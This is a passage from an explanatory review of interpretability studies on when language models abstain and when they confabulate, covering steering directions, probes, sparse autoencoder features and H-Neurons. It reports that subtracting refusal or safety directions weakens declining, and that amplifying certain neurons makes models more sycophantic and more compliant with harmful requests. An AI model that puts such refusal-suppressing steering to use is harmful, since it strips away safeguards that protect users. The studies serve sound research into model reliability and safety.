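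One of Kazei's control experiments shows that this is a real risk. Kazei ran Qwen3-1.7B on 30 prompts that it normally declines, adding random vectors longer than the model's own activation. One of the three vectors turned 16 of the 30 abstentions into wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues report no random control for amplification. The labels are a further problem, because amplifying a component like the one in the middle row of the table would push the model towards an answer. The smaller factors are therefore more informative, and neither group is clearly stronger at those factors.

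### Late abstention and the opening word

The running total is better evidence that the push to answer comes first, because it does not depend on the labels. But a late drop in the total could mean either that the network has only a weak signal for abstaining until its last layers, or that it detects earlier that it can't answer and turns that into an opening word only at the end.

The running total cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it includes only what each component adds directly to the opening tokens at the last position of the prompt. A feature that detects an unknown name at the name's own position adds nothing there, even if later components depend on it. Nguyen and colleagues also used direct contributions to choose the candidates for gates, so they would probably have missed such a feature. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the features for known and unknown names distinguish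 the two long before the 80% mark.

Other decisions also form well before a model expresses them. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a probe in a model's middle layers could identify which option it would choose on a multiple-choice question by the time it had read the last option. At the tokens just before the answer, probes could identify the choice only in late layers. When the researchers changed which letter went with which option, probes could identify the new letter only in late layers and only near the answer. They conclude that the model first selects the content of an option and later attaches the letter. More generally, *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a study of safety refusal, cites earlier work in which the output token becomes fixed in late layers.

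A word that opens an abstention may appear late for the same reason. This does not fully explain the results, because a word that opens an answer must also reach the output, yet its support builds up earlier. Perhaps common openings such as "The" gain support in almost any context, while an apology needs information about the particular question. If so, the early push to answer would exist, but it would be weak evidence of what the model has determined about its own knowledge.

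Models may even make part of the decision to abstain after they answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models first answered a question and then decided whether to commit to the answer or abstain. In one model, a probe on the activations just after the answer predicted that decision with an AUROC of about 0.94. In Gemma 3 27B, the decision accounted for 58% of the variation in the scores of such a probe, while correctness accounted for only 3% of the variation in the scores of a probe trained to predict correctness. Most of the decision signal was absent at the end of the question. Models can apparently use an answer they have produced to decide whether to abstain, and a margin calculated before the first token doesn't capture this.

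### Kazei's 784 questions

Kazei's 784 questions cover science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 concern well-known facts, 153 obscure ones, and 488 events after the training data ended. Kazei included the obscure questions so that errors would not occur almost only on questions about recent events.

Qwen3-1.7B answered 89 of the well-known questions correctly and 54 wrongly. It never abstained on these or on the obscure questions. In reply to one obscure question, it named Theodore Roosevelt as the 27th US president, with an average token probability of about 0.95. The 27th president was William Howard Taft. On the recent questions, it gave 95 correct answers and 246 wrong ones, and abstained 147 times. It seems to abstain when a question sounds too recent rather than when it lacks the answer.

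Even some of these abstentions are doubtful. When asked who became Treasury Secretary in January 2025, the model replied that there was no Secretary of the Treasury as of that month. Kazei had Qwen3-1.7B grade its own replies, and it counted this false statement as an abstention. A stricter grader with web search classified 38 of the 147 abstentions as wrong answers. The benchmark is also flawed, because 107 of its recent questions have answers that, by its own dates, predate the stated cutoff.

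Kazei trained probes to predict whether the model would abstain or answer wrongly, using the activation before the first token. As a check, Kazei compared these with four classifiers that used only the question. One used words and pairs of words, and another used simple properties such as the question's length and any year it mentioned. The third added the subject area, and the fourth added both the subject area and the expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was 89.4% accurate and the best classifier was 82.0% accurate. On recent questions alone, the figures were 87.0% and 77.4%.

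The probe's advantage was larger in Gemma 2 2B, at 16.3 percentage points. In Llama 3.2 3B it was 2.2 points, which is within the noise, but that model declined so many of these questions that there was little left to predict. On two other trivia datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe for Llama's abstentions beat the question-only classifiers by 18 and 25 points, respectively.

These results show that the activations contain information beyond the question's wording, but not that the model has assessed its own knowledge. As Kazei notes, the last layer's activation produces the first token, so it must contain information about whether that token opens an abstention.

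### Three directions and one forced word

Kazei next tried to turn wrong answers into abstentions by steering Qwen3-1.7B, using three directions. The first came from the probe. The second came from a sparse autoencoder feature associated with "As", the word that opens nearly all of this model's abstentions ("As of my knowledge cutoff..."). Kazei found the third by searching for the vector that most raised the probability of such openings. The directions are 50 to 81 degrees apart, so some are nearly perpendicular.

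Kazei added each vector once, in the last layer at the end of the prompt, and let the model write the rest of its reply as usual. The table shows the results for the probe's direction, with 30 questions for each type of original reply. The strengths are fractions of the activation's length.

| Original reply | Outcome | 0.3 away from abstaining | No change | 0.9 towards abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
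| Wrong answer | Opens like an abstention | 3% | 10% | 97% |
| Wrong answer | Ends as an abstention | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Abstention | Ends as an abstention | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstention | Ends as a wrong answer | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct answer | Ends as a correct answer | 100% | 100% | 57% |

Steering towards abstention almost always changed the opening of the reply, but fewer than a third of the altered replies ended as abstentions. For example, without steering, the model named Luis Llosa as the director of the film *Emilia Pérez*, which Jacques Audiard directed. After steering, its reply began like an abstention, with "As of 2024", but then gave another wrong name, Miguel Ángel Martínez.

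Kazei then forced the reply to begin with "As", without steering the activations. This turned 37% of the wrong answers into abstentions, compared with 30% for the probe's direction and 27 to 30% for the autoencoder feature. Forcing "No" instead turned 27% into abstentions. With only 30 questions in each test, these differences could easily be chance. Steering in the last layer thus achieved no more than forcing the first word. The directions select that word, and the model then continues the text as it usually would.

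The effect depends on the vector's direction as well as its strength. At strengths up to 0.9, random vectors turned at most 13% of wrong answers into abstentions. Steering worked better in Gemma 2 2B, where a vector about six times as long as the activation turned 87% of wrong answers into abstentions and one slightly shorter than the activation turned 40%, compared with 3 to 20% for random vectors. Llama 3.2 3B gave only 12 wrong answers to recent questions, too few for a clear test.

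Steering Qwen3-1.7B away from abstention turned most of its abstentions into wrong answers and very few into correct ones, so abstaining had rarely suppressed a correct answer. The steering did not affect its existing correct answers. Haiku behaved similarly when Lindsey and colleagues inhibited its "can't answer" features. In both models, an attempt at an answer is available whenever abstention fails.

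Kazei also steered Qwen3-1.7B along a direction that distinguishes correct from incorrect answers. This changed a few answers, but about equally often whether the steering was toward correct or incorrect answers. Kazei's explanation is that a model can always produce the opening of an abstention, while a correct answer requires a particular fact that no single direction can supply.

### The missing confabulation feature

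Kazei searched the 32,768 features of an autoencoder for Qwen3 and did not find one for confabulation, though we might expect one if abstention has an identifiable feature. The feature that best distinguished wrong answers from correct ones responded to words about awards. It was active on 22% of the wrong answers because the model does badly on questions about prizes. Other candidates also reflected the topic or phrasing of the question. Kazei therefore treats confabulation as an ordinary attempt to answer.

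The autoencoder, which its developers trained on the base model, accounted for only half of the variance in the assistant's activations, so the search could have missed a confabulation signal in the other half. It could also have missed one in a combination of features or in an earlier layer.

One result resembles what Nguyen and colleagues found. The feature associated with "As" was active on every abstention and on 49% of the wrong answers, though its average activity on wrong answers was about a third of its level on abstentions. So in many of its confabulations, Qwen3-1.7B had some tendency to open with an abstention, but it was too weak to determine the output.

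### Opposite defaults

Based on these results, Kazei claims that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and abstains only in response to a cue, while Gemma 2 and Claude abstain by default unless a familiar name suppresses the abstention. Kazei groups Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma and Claude, and suggests that post-training determines which default a model has. The table shows how differently the three small models behave.

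| | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of failures on recent questions that were abstentions | 37% | 55% | 97.5% |
| Abstentions on PopQA | 1.7% | Almost none | 63% |
| Abstentions on TriviaQA | 1.2% | Almost none | 31.5% |

The claim about Qwen is well supported, since even invented names did not make the largest Qwen3 model in Brzezinka's tests abstain.

Gemma 2 2B fits its assigned group poorly. It abstained at most five times on each trivia set, so it too seems to decline mainly when a question sounds recent. Ferrando and colleagues did not establish that Gemma abstains by default, because their interventions had much the same effects as they would have in network B.

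It is not known whether Llama resembles network A or network B. Its high rate of abstention does not settle the question, and neither does the failure to find a confabulation feature in it. Lindsey and colleagues attribute confabulation in Haiku to "known answer" features that also support correct answers, so a search for a feature specific to confabulation might fail there too. In Qwen3-1.7B, the features that best separated wrong answers from abstentions were also active on correct answers.

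Kazei gives evidence that post-training, rather than size, determines whether a model answers or abstains by default. Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B but abstained on 1.6% of PopQA questions, about as rarely as Qwen3-1.7B. Llama 3's developers, by contrast, describe training it to decline questions that it would otherwise get wrong.

Llama also has a much clearer internal signal of whether its answers are correct. On PopQA, a probe for correctness beat the question-only classifiers by 24.9 points in Llama and 4.4 in Qwen3-1.7B. On TriviaQA, the advantages were 21.3 and 9.6 points. Most of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei excluded its abstentions. When Kazei trained a probe for Llama on one set of questions and tested it on another, it kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. The probes for Gemma and Qwen lost all of theirs. Kazei suggests that training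 a model to abstain selectively forces it to develop such a signal. But Llama and Qwen also differ in their pretraining data, and Kazei acknowledges that a fair test would change the post-training within a single family of models.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) offers further evidence that post-training can raise the rate of abstention. When a true-or-false question includes a third option, "Unknown", models choose it too often, and they choose it just as often when its label is a random word such as "Cerulean". Based on tests of Olmo-3-7B and Gemma models, the study attributes this excess to instruction tuning, the stage of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Post-training can therefore make a model abstain more without making it better at recognising what it doesn't know.

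### How far these models differ from Haiku

Anthropic found that Claude declines by default, which it called counter-intuitive. Although the two later studies appear to support the expected view that models answer by default, an early push to answer is compatible with the circuit in Haiku. The word "sport" pushed Haiku towards an answer even for the invented athlete, and a measure like the commit-abstain margin would record that push too.

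Some of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in method. Lindsey and colleagues separated the activity of each MLP sublayer into many features, so they could see one feature promote an apology and another suppress it. Nguyen and colleagues assigned each sublayer a single number. If a sublayer contained both features, that number would show only their net effect. The studies also used different questions, and abstaining because a document is missing may not involve the features that respond to an unfamiliar name.

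The models do behave differently. On the same PopQA questions, Llama 3.2 3B abstained far more often than Qwen3-1.7B, and the choice of instrument cannot explain that difference. Haiku and Qwen3 also responded differently to invented people.

Llama 3.2 3B shows most clearly that whether a model abstains by default is separate from when its push to answer begins, because both studies included it. Kazei groups it with the models that abstain by default. In the analysis by Nguyen and colleagues, it has one of the strongest answer-first patterns, with no abstention-promoting components in the first 60% of its layers. Both descriptions could be true, since a constant push towards abstention in the last few layers would make abstaining the default however early the push to answer began.

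## How small the internal switch for abstaining is

Several studies suggest that the mechanism that switches a model to abstaining is small, because adding one direction to the model's activations is enough to make it abstain. Searches for an equally compact marker of confabulation have given mixed results. However, a small switch is weak evidence that abstaining is simpler than confabulating.

### What one direction can show

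The problem is clearest for steering in the last layer. If we leave out a rescaling step, the logit of token $t$ is $w_t \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final vector and $w_t$ is a fixed vector for that token. Adding $\alpha d$ to $h$ changes the gap between the logits of tokens $a$ and $b$ by

$$\alpha\,(w_a - w_b)\cdot d$$

whatever the question was. If $d$ favours "Unfortunately" over every other token, a large enough $\alpha$ will make the model open with that word. Most words have such a direction, including "basketball". Abstentions tend to open with the same few words, so one direction can start nearly all of them, as in Kazei's experiments on Qwen3-1.7B. Confabulations open with whatever name or date the question calls for. We would not expect a single last-layer direction to produce them all, even if confabulating needed no machinery of its own.

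Steering in the middle layers is better evidence, because the later layers still have to turn the change into a reply. But the researcher chooses when to steer the model, and in ordinary use the network has to determine that itself.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested steering both on prompts that a model should decline and on prompts that it should answer. They derived eleven steering directions from different kinds of request that a model might decline, including harmful requests, requests with missing details and requests beyond the model's abilities. For each of three models, they chose 200 test prompts so that the unsteered model handled exactly half correctly. In 30 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, strong steering made the model decline at least 90% of both the prompts it should have declined and those it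 should have answered. Accuracy ended up between 47.5% and 53.5%, compared with 50% for a model that declined everything. Steering changed how often the models declined but hardly improved their choice of which prompts to decline.

### Ambiguity, missing knowledge and human values

Itai and colleagues asked whether abstaining for different reasons involves the same direction. They mainly studied Qwen3-4B, set to write out its reasoning before answering, and also tested Llama 3.2 3B. They built pairs of prompts that share a template and differ only in the part that gives a reason to abstain. For example, deleting "2006" from a question about when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out makes the question ambiguous. Replacing *Pride and Prejudice* with an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*, makes a question about its author unanswerable. For abstaining because of human values, they replaced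 the harmful part of an instruction with something harmless.

As Brzezinka did for familiarity, they derived each direction from the difference between two average activations, one for 64 prompts that call for abstention and one for their 64 answerable partners. They tested the directions on 128 other pairs for each reason, adding or subtracting 16 units in one layer at a time, whereas the two averages are up to about 100 units apart in some layers. In the middle layers, adding a direction made Qwen3-4B abstain more often on ambiguous questions and on questions about invented things. The model already declined every harmful instruction, so adding a direction could not increase abstention there. Subtracting a direction reduced abstention for all three reasons, while random vectors had no systematic effect.

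Adding a direction also made the model decline more questions it should have answered, as in the experiments by Joad and colleagues. Directions derived from unmatched prompts, which came from separate datasets, had weaker effects. They probably mixed the reason for abstaining with differences in topic and style.

This steering changed more than the opening of the reply, unlike a last-layer push. When asked about the last no-hitter by the Eco Tough-Guys, an invented baseball team, Qwen3-4B normally replied that no such team was on record. With the missing-knowledge direction subtracted, the model placed the team in a real league in its written reasoning and gave the date June 15th, 2023. One direction therefore influenced whether the model treated the team as real. However, the test questions came from the same templates as the questions used to find the directions, so the results may not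 carry over to other kinds of questions.

The three directions are very different. The cosine similarity between the most effective ones was 0.19 for missing knowledge and human values, 0.16 for ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 for ambiguity and human values. Random vectors of this size would typically have a cosine similarity within 0.02 of zero. Although the directions differ, subtracting the human-values direction still made the model name an actress for a film character who does not exist. With a cosine similarity of 0.19, moving the activations 16 units along one direction also moves them about 3 units along the other. Itai and colleagues saw noticeable effects at low strengths, so this overlap might be enough to explain the invented actress.

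Subtracting the human-values direction reduced abstention on ambiguous questions, but subtracting the ambiguity direction left safety refusals unchanged. The overlap between the two directions cannot fully explain this difference, because overlap is symmetric. One possible reason is that Qwen3-4B had such a strong tendency to refuse harmful instructions that a small change made no difference.

### Comparison with safety refusal

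*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one direction was both necessary and sufficient for chat models to refuse harmful requests. According to Joad and colleagues, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that several independent directions can each control refusal. Joad and colleagues found that the directions for the eleven kinds of request they studied form two clusters, one for safety and content policy and the other for missing details and lack of ability. The safety direction accounted for only part of the refusals in the other cluster. Using sparse autoencoders, they also found a small core of features common to all eleven kinds and many features specific to a few kinds, and they describe the directions as different mixtures of these features.

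That work has no separate category for missing knowledge. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, directly compared refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals for safety. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, each set sharing a topic and template. One prompt asks about something invented or unsupported, another asks about something real but sensitive, and the other two are their answerable counterparts. They studied Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, and versions of each that they trained further on both kinds of refusal. They found a much larger overlap than in Qwen3-4B.

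| Study | Directions compared | Model | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itai and colleagues | Missing knowledge and human values | Qwen3-4B | 0.19 |
| Joad and colleagues | Eleven kinds of declined request | Gemma 2 9B | Typically 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Son and colleagues | Missing knowledge and safety | Six models | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Kazei | The same abstentions, by three methods | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.16 to 0.64 |

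In the last row, Kazei's three directions all make the same model open with the same kind of abstention, yet the cosine between two of them is only 0.16. A low cosine between missing-knowledge and safety directions in the other rows therefore does not show that they have separate mechanisms.

A high cosine can also be misleading. Son and colleagues kept only prompts that all six models handled as intended, so both of their directions partly reflect that the model is about to decline. They also report the cosine at the layer where it is highest. Some of the missing-knowledge prompts may also have been safety prompts, since the topics include access to personal data and cybersecurity abuse. For example, a model might decline to find an invented person's phone number partly on privacy grounds.

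Son and colleagues also split each direction into a part along the line midway between the two and a remainder, and found that the common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95. This sounds like almost complete overlap, but the length depends only on the cosine $c$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + c}{2}}$$

Two perpendicular directions, with no overlap at all, would score 0.71. The cosine of 0.19 from Qwen3-4B would give 0.77.

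Son and colleagues got more informative results from probes. A probe trained to distinguish safety refusals from paired answerable prompts was 80 to 86% accurate on missing-knowledge prompts. A probe trained on missing knowledge was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. They infer that safety refusal depends more on the component common to both kinds of abstention, while missing-knowledge abstention depends more on something specific to it. But privacy concerns in the missing-knowledge prompts could also produce this asymmetry.

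They propose that a model first commits to declining and then specifies why, because the direction specific to missing knowledge becomes prominent only in the last layers. In those layers, the common direction favours words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two directions separates words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". The late component may therefore concern the wording of the reply more than the reason for it. A network also cannot commit to declining until something in the prompt gives it a reason to, and the asymmetry between the probes was already present in the early layers.

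The studies are consistent with a model in which different detectors feed a partly shared mechanism for declining. So are Lim and colleagues' steering results, in which the abstention and safety directions overlapped but led to different replies. Under this model, abstention would be easier to add to a network that already refuses harmful requests, because much of the output machinery would already exist, but the network would still need a detector for missing knowledge.

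### H-Neurons

If confabulation had a similarly small mechanism, size would give no reason to call abstaining simpler. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for one among individual neurons, the units inside an MLP sublayer. They asked six assistant models trivia questions ten times each, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever abstaining. They then measured each neuron's contribution while the model was producing the words of the answer itself:

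$$c_j = \frac{\lVert h^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $h$ is the sublayer's output and $h^{(j)}$ is the part of it that comes from neuron $j$.

A classifier learned to use these contributions to recognise wrong answers, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons, for "hallucination". The table compares classifiers that used these neurons with classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The test sets contained equal numbers of faithful and hallucinated replies, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

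| Model | H-Neurons per 100,000 | Trivia: H-Neurons / random | Invented things: H-Neurons / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 78% / 62% | 91% / 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1 | 81% / 61% | 87% / 57% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 77% / 62% | 72% / 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18 | 84% / 65% | 96% / 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 70% / 56% | 43% / 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 83% / 68% | 97% / 70% |

The method selected only about nine such neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and 160 in Mistral 7B, out of about 459,000 in each model. But the count depends on the strength of the penalty, which Gao and colleagues tuned for each model. When several neurons carry the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and discard the rest. Other neurons may therefore carry the same signal, even though this few are enough for a fairly good prediction.

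The results for invented things are also hard to interpret. A faithful reply to a question about a non-existent medicine must presumably decline to answer or challenge the premise, so the classifiers may have been separating answers from abstentions, which are visibly different kinds of text. This would help explain why 160 random neurons in Mistral 7B did so well. The trivia results are more relevant to confabulation in the narrow sense, although a model may always get a question wrong because of a false belief rather than missing knowledge.

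Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying their activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, adopt false statements from a supplied passage, abandon correct answers when a user expressed doubt, and comply with harmful requests. There were exceptions, including one model that deferred less to users at high factors. Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they seem to want at the expense of truth or safety. They see confabulation as one result of this tendency.

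On that account, H-Neurons are not specific to missing knowledge. A model that drops a correct answer under pressure had the knowledge it needed, and users often want a model to follow a supplied passage. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped the sparse features of several models into clusters by function (270 in Gemma 2 2B). They separate hallucination, which they treat as a disruption in how a model represents information, from sycophancy and failures to refuse, which they treat as disruptions in how it controls its behaviour. If that division is right, over-compliance explains at most part of confabulation.

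Gao and colleagues traced the neurons to pretraining in two ways. Classifiers trained on the assistants also distinguished right from wrong answers in the corresponding base models, with AUROCs well above 0.5 for all six. In most of the models, the neurons' weights had changed less during post-training than the average neuron's. These results fit Kalai and colleagues' theory that pretraining leads to confabulation, but they don't show that pretraining built a mechanism for confabulating, because a general tendency to produce the expected kind of answer would give the same results.

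### A direction for making things up

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to hallucinate. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the method and apply it to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each trait, researchers write five pairs of standing instructions, one to encourage the trait and one to suppress it. The model answers 20 questions under each instruction, giving 200 replies. The persona vector is the average activation over replies that should show the trait, minus the average over replies that should not.

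Izawa and colleagues found that adding the vectors for six traits, including hallucination, made models express those traits more strongly under neutral instructions. A few attention heads in one layer contributed strongly to all six. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hallucination vector worked best when added one attention layer earlier than the others. The other vectors changed scores on a test of general knowledge by at most 0.5%, but the hallucination vector changed them more. Adding it therefore changes the model's answers to questions it can normally get right, as well as making it fill gaps in its knowledge.

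These experiments show that one direction can be enough to make a model fabricate, but not that a model uses this direction when it confabulates without being told to. A model told to make things up may be doing something closer to playing a role or lying, and the same activations need not occur when it gets an obscure athlete's birthplace wrong.

If the suppressing instructions led the model to admit ignorance, the vector runs from abstaining to fabricating and could be largely an abstention direction with the sign reversed. Researchers could check this by measuring the cosine between the vector and an abstention direction from the same model. A strongly negative value would suggest that one switch serves both behaviours, so neither would be simpler in terms of size.

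### Reconciling the markers with the null result

Kazei found no feature for confabulation in Qwen3-1.7B. This seems to conflict with H-Neurons and the hallucination vector, but the studies measured activations at different times. Kazei read them before the first token of the reply, while Gao and colleagues measured neurons during the answer and Chen and colleagues averaged over the whole reply. Kazei acknowledges this limit and cites earlier work in which information about truthfulness was concentrated in the answer tokens. A signal for confabulation might appear only once the model is producing a name it has little basis for. Such a signal could help detect a confabulation, but it would come too late to explain why the model began to answer.

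They also looked for different things. Kazei wanted a single feature that marked wrong answers, whereas Gao and colleagues combined several neurons, none of which has to be a good marker alone. Gao and colleagues compared H-Neurons with random neurons but had no question-only classifiers like Kazei's, so some H-Neurons may respond to subjects on which a model does badly. But their classifiers carried over from general trivia to biomedical questions, with accuracies of 66 to 76%, so subject matter is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

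The models also differ, since none of the six Gao and colleagues studied is a Qwen model. Applying their method to Qwen3-1.7B, with question-only classifiers for comparison, would show whether the disagreement comes from the model or the method. Finding H-Neurons there too could still fit Kazei's view that confabulation is an ordinary attempt to answer. Neurons that promote giving the user an answer would also be active in many correct replies, and they might be more active in wrong ones only because less recalled information competes with them.

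## Where recognising a name is not knowing the answer

A model can recognise a name without knowing the particular fact it is asked about. Haiku recognised Andrej Karpathy and still credited him with a paper he did not write. Brzezinka found the same problem across many names when Bielik-11B described real people and places. The model's answers were correct 6% of the time for the least popular tenth of names and 68% for the most popular tenth, so about a third were wrong even for the names it should recognise most easily.

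### Six reasons to abstain

An unfamiliar name is only one sign that a model lacks what it needs to answer. The table lists six situations in which a model should abstain, roughly in order of how much it has to work out before it can tell.

| Situation | What the model has to detect | Can it do so before attempting an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| An invented person | The name is unfamiliar | Yes, at the last token of the name |
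| An event after the training data ended | The event is too recent | Yes, if the question gives a date |
| A missing document | The supplied text lacks the answer | Yes, but it has to search the text |
| A false premise | The question contradicts a known fact | Yes, if it recalls that fact while reading |
| A famous person and an obscure fact | It has no stored answer to this question | Partly, but a wrong association can resemble a stored fact |
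| A calculation beyond its ability | Some step will go wrong | Only by estimating the difficulty, since it hasn't carried out the steps |

Qwen3-1.7B abstained only on Kazei's questions about recent events, possibly because nearly all of them named a year. A date is an easy but crude cue, because a question about who holds an office "now" also depends on recent information but contains no date.

### Predicting correctness from the question

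*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) is an early Anthropic study of whether a model can judge its knowledge before answering. It compares two estimates. P(True) is the probability a model gives that a proposed answer is correct, so it requires an answer first. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer correctly. An extra output learns to predict it from the question alone.

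After training on trivia, P(IK) partly distinguished the maths, coding and story-completion problems a model could solve from those it could not, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant document or hint, although its training had included only bare questions, so it was sensitive to missing information as well as to unfamiliar names. P(True) became more accurate when the model saw several of its own answers before judging one of them, though this required generating those answers first.

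A high P(IK) might only mean that a question is easy for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability but different pretraining data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar signal in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations at the end of trivia questions it got right and subtracted the average for those it got wrong. They then tested the resulting direction on questions about other subjects and compared it with a classifier that used only the question's text. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

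| Questions | Activation direction | Question text only |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68 to 0.83 | 0.58 to 0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73 to 0.88 | 0.66 to 0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59 to 0.77 | 0.57 to 0.64 |
| School maths problems | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.60 |

On trivia, the text-only classifier did better than the one using activations in five of the six models. The activations did better on new subjects, so they contain some information about the model's knowledge that carries over from one subject to another. Their advantage was smaller for Olympic medals, where a question combines a famous event, a familiar sport and an obscure result. Kazei's obscure questions are similar, and on those the probe for Qwen3-1.7B did 2.5 percentage points worse than the best question-only classifier.

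Some of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested replied "I don't know" even though they were pressed for an answer. These replies scored low on the direction, below most wrong answers. High-scoring wrong answers were often close to correct, such as 1892 for the birth year of A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. The direction seems to measure something like confidence, which falls when the model has little relevant information but not when its answer is slightly wrong.

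The near-chance results on maths show that a direction learned from trivia does not transfer to calculation, but success at calculation can still be predicted to some degree. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on maths problems and reached AUROCs above 0.7 for several models before the models wrote anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a similar signal for whether a model's first attempt at a program will pass its tests, though prompt length alone also predicts this better than chance.

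These estimates are harder to read from the activations when the model reasons more before answering. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its success rate on maths rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe still scored 0.76 at high effort, so the activations contained information that the linear probe missed. On competition problems, linear probes predicted how hard human students find a problem (rank correlation 0.83 to 0.87) better than they predicted the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). A gate based on such a signal might decline problems that are hard for people but not for the model.

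### Recalling an association that is wrong

Probes for correctness may mainly detect whether a model is retrieving something it has stored. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, for which they had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual statements. A model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near "Chicago" may correctly say he worked there. The same association may lead it to say he was born there, though he was born in Honolulu.

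To separate such errors from guesses about unfamiliar people, the researchers blocked attention from the name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer associated if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and unassociated otherwise. The table gives the AUROCs of different detectors at distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers in Llama 3 8B.

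| Information used | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the name | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Retrieving a wrong association looks much like retrieving a fact. Part of this result follows from the definitions, because Cheang and colleagues classed errors as associated when they relied on the name, as correct answers do. But they found the same resemblance when they altered activations at the name and at the last token, and they had not used those tests to sort the errors. The scores of 0.65 and 0.69 suggest that the activations still carry a weak signal of whether an answer is true.

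A famous name does not always produce a misleading association. Among the most popular third of subjects by Wikipedia page views, 34% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 14% were associated ones. For many obscure facts about famous people, the model apparently retrieves little, and a gate could detect that. The activation at the last token also identified unassociated errors better than the name's popularity did, which suggests that the activation reflects more than how well known the person is.

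Cheang and colleagues then tested whether Llama could learn to abstain on each kind of question. They fine-tuned it to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors, where it had little to recall, and to keep its answers to 1,000 that it had got right. The model then declined 82% of new unassociated questions. It declined only 28% of associated ones, about the same rate as for questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%). When they trained it on 1,000 associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new associated questions.

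### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

A model can also be confidently wrong when it has the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia and search questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, then put them in slightly different settings. In one, a child asked for help with a school project. In another, two students were taking a test on which guessing was better than leaving a blank.

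The new settings caused some errors, and the researchers measured the model's certainty in each, using the probability of the answer's first token as one measure. They set a threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones, and 10 to 40% of the errors exceeded it. About 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B and at least 0.9 in the assistant version, so low certainty was an even less reliable sign of error after post-training.

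For Mistral 7B on trivia, the sets of confident errors from the two settings overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size, so these errors were not random lapses. The percentages do not measure how common such errors are in ordinary use, because they cover only questions the model could answer, asked in settings chosen to provoke mistakes. The errors are not confabulations by Kim and colleagues' strict definition, but they still pose a problem for any gate that relies on familiarity or certainty. The subject may be familiar, the knowledge is available and the model is confident, so none of these signals favours abstaining.

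### Missing evidence in videos

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images and video, can be tested on a different kind of missing information. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, created 1,404 pairs of physics questions using simulated videos. One question in each pair has a definite answer. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the video ends too early to predict it, or the question itself is unanswerable. They scored 16 models by

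$$\text{score} = A \times \max(0,\; R - F)$$

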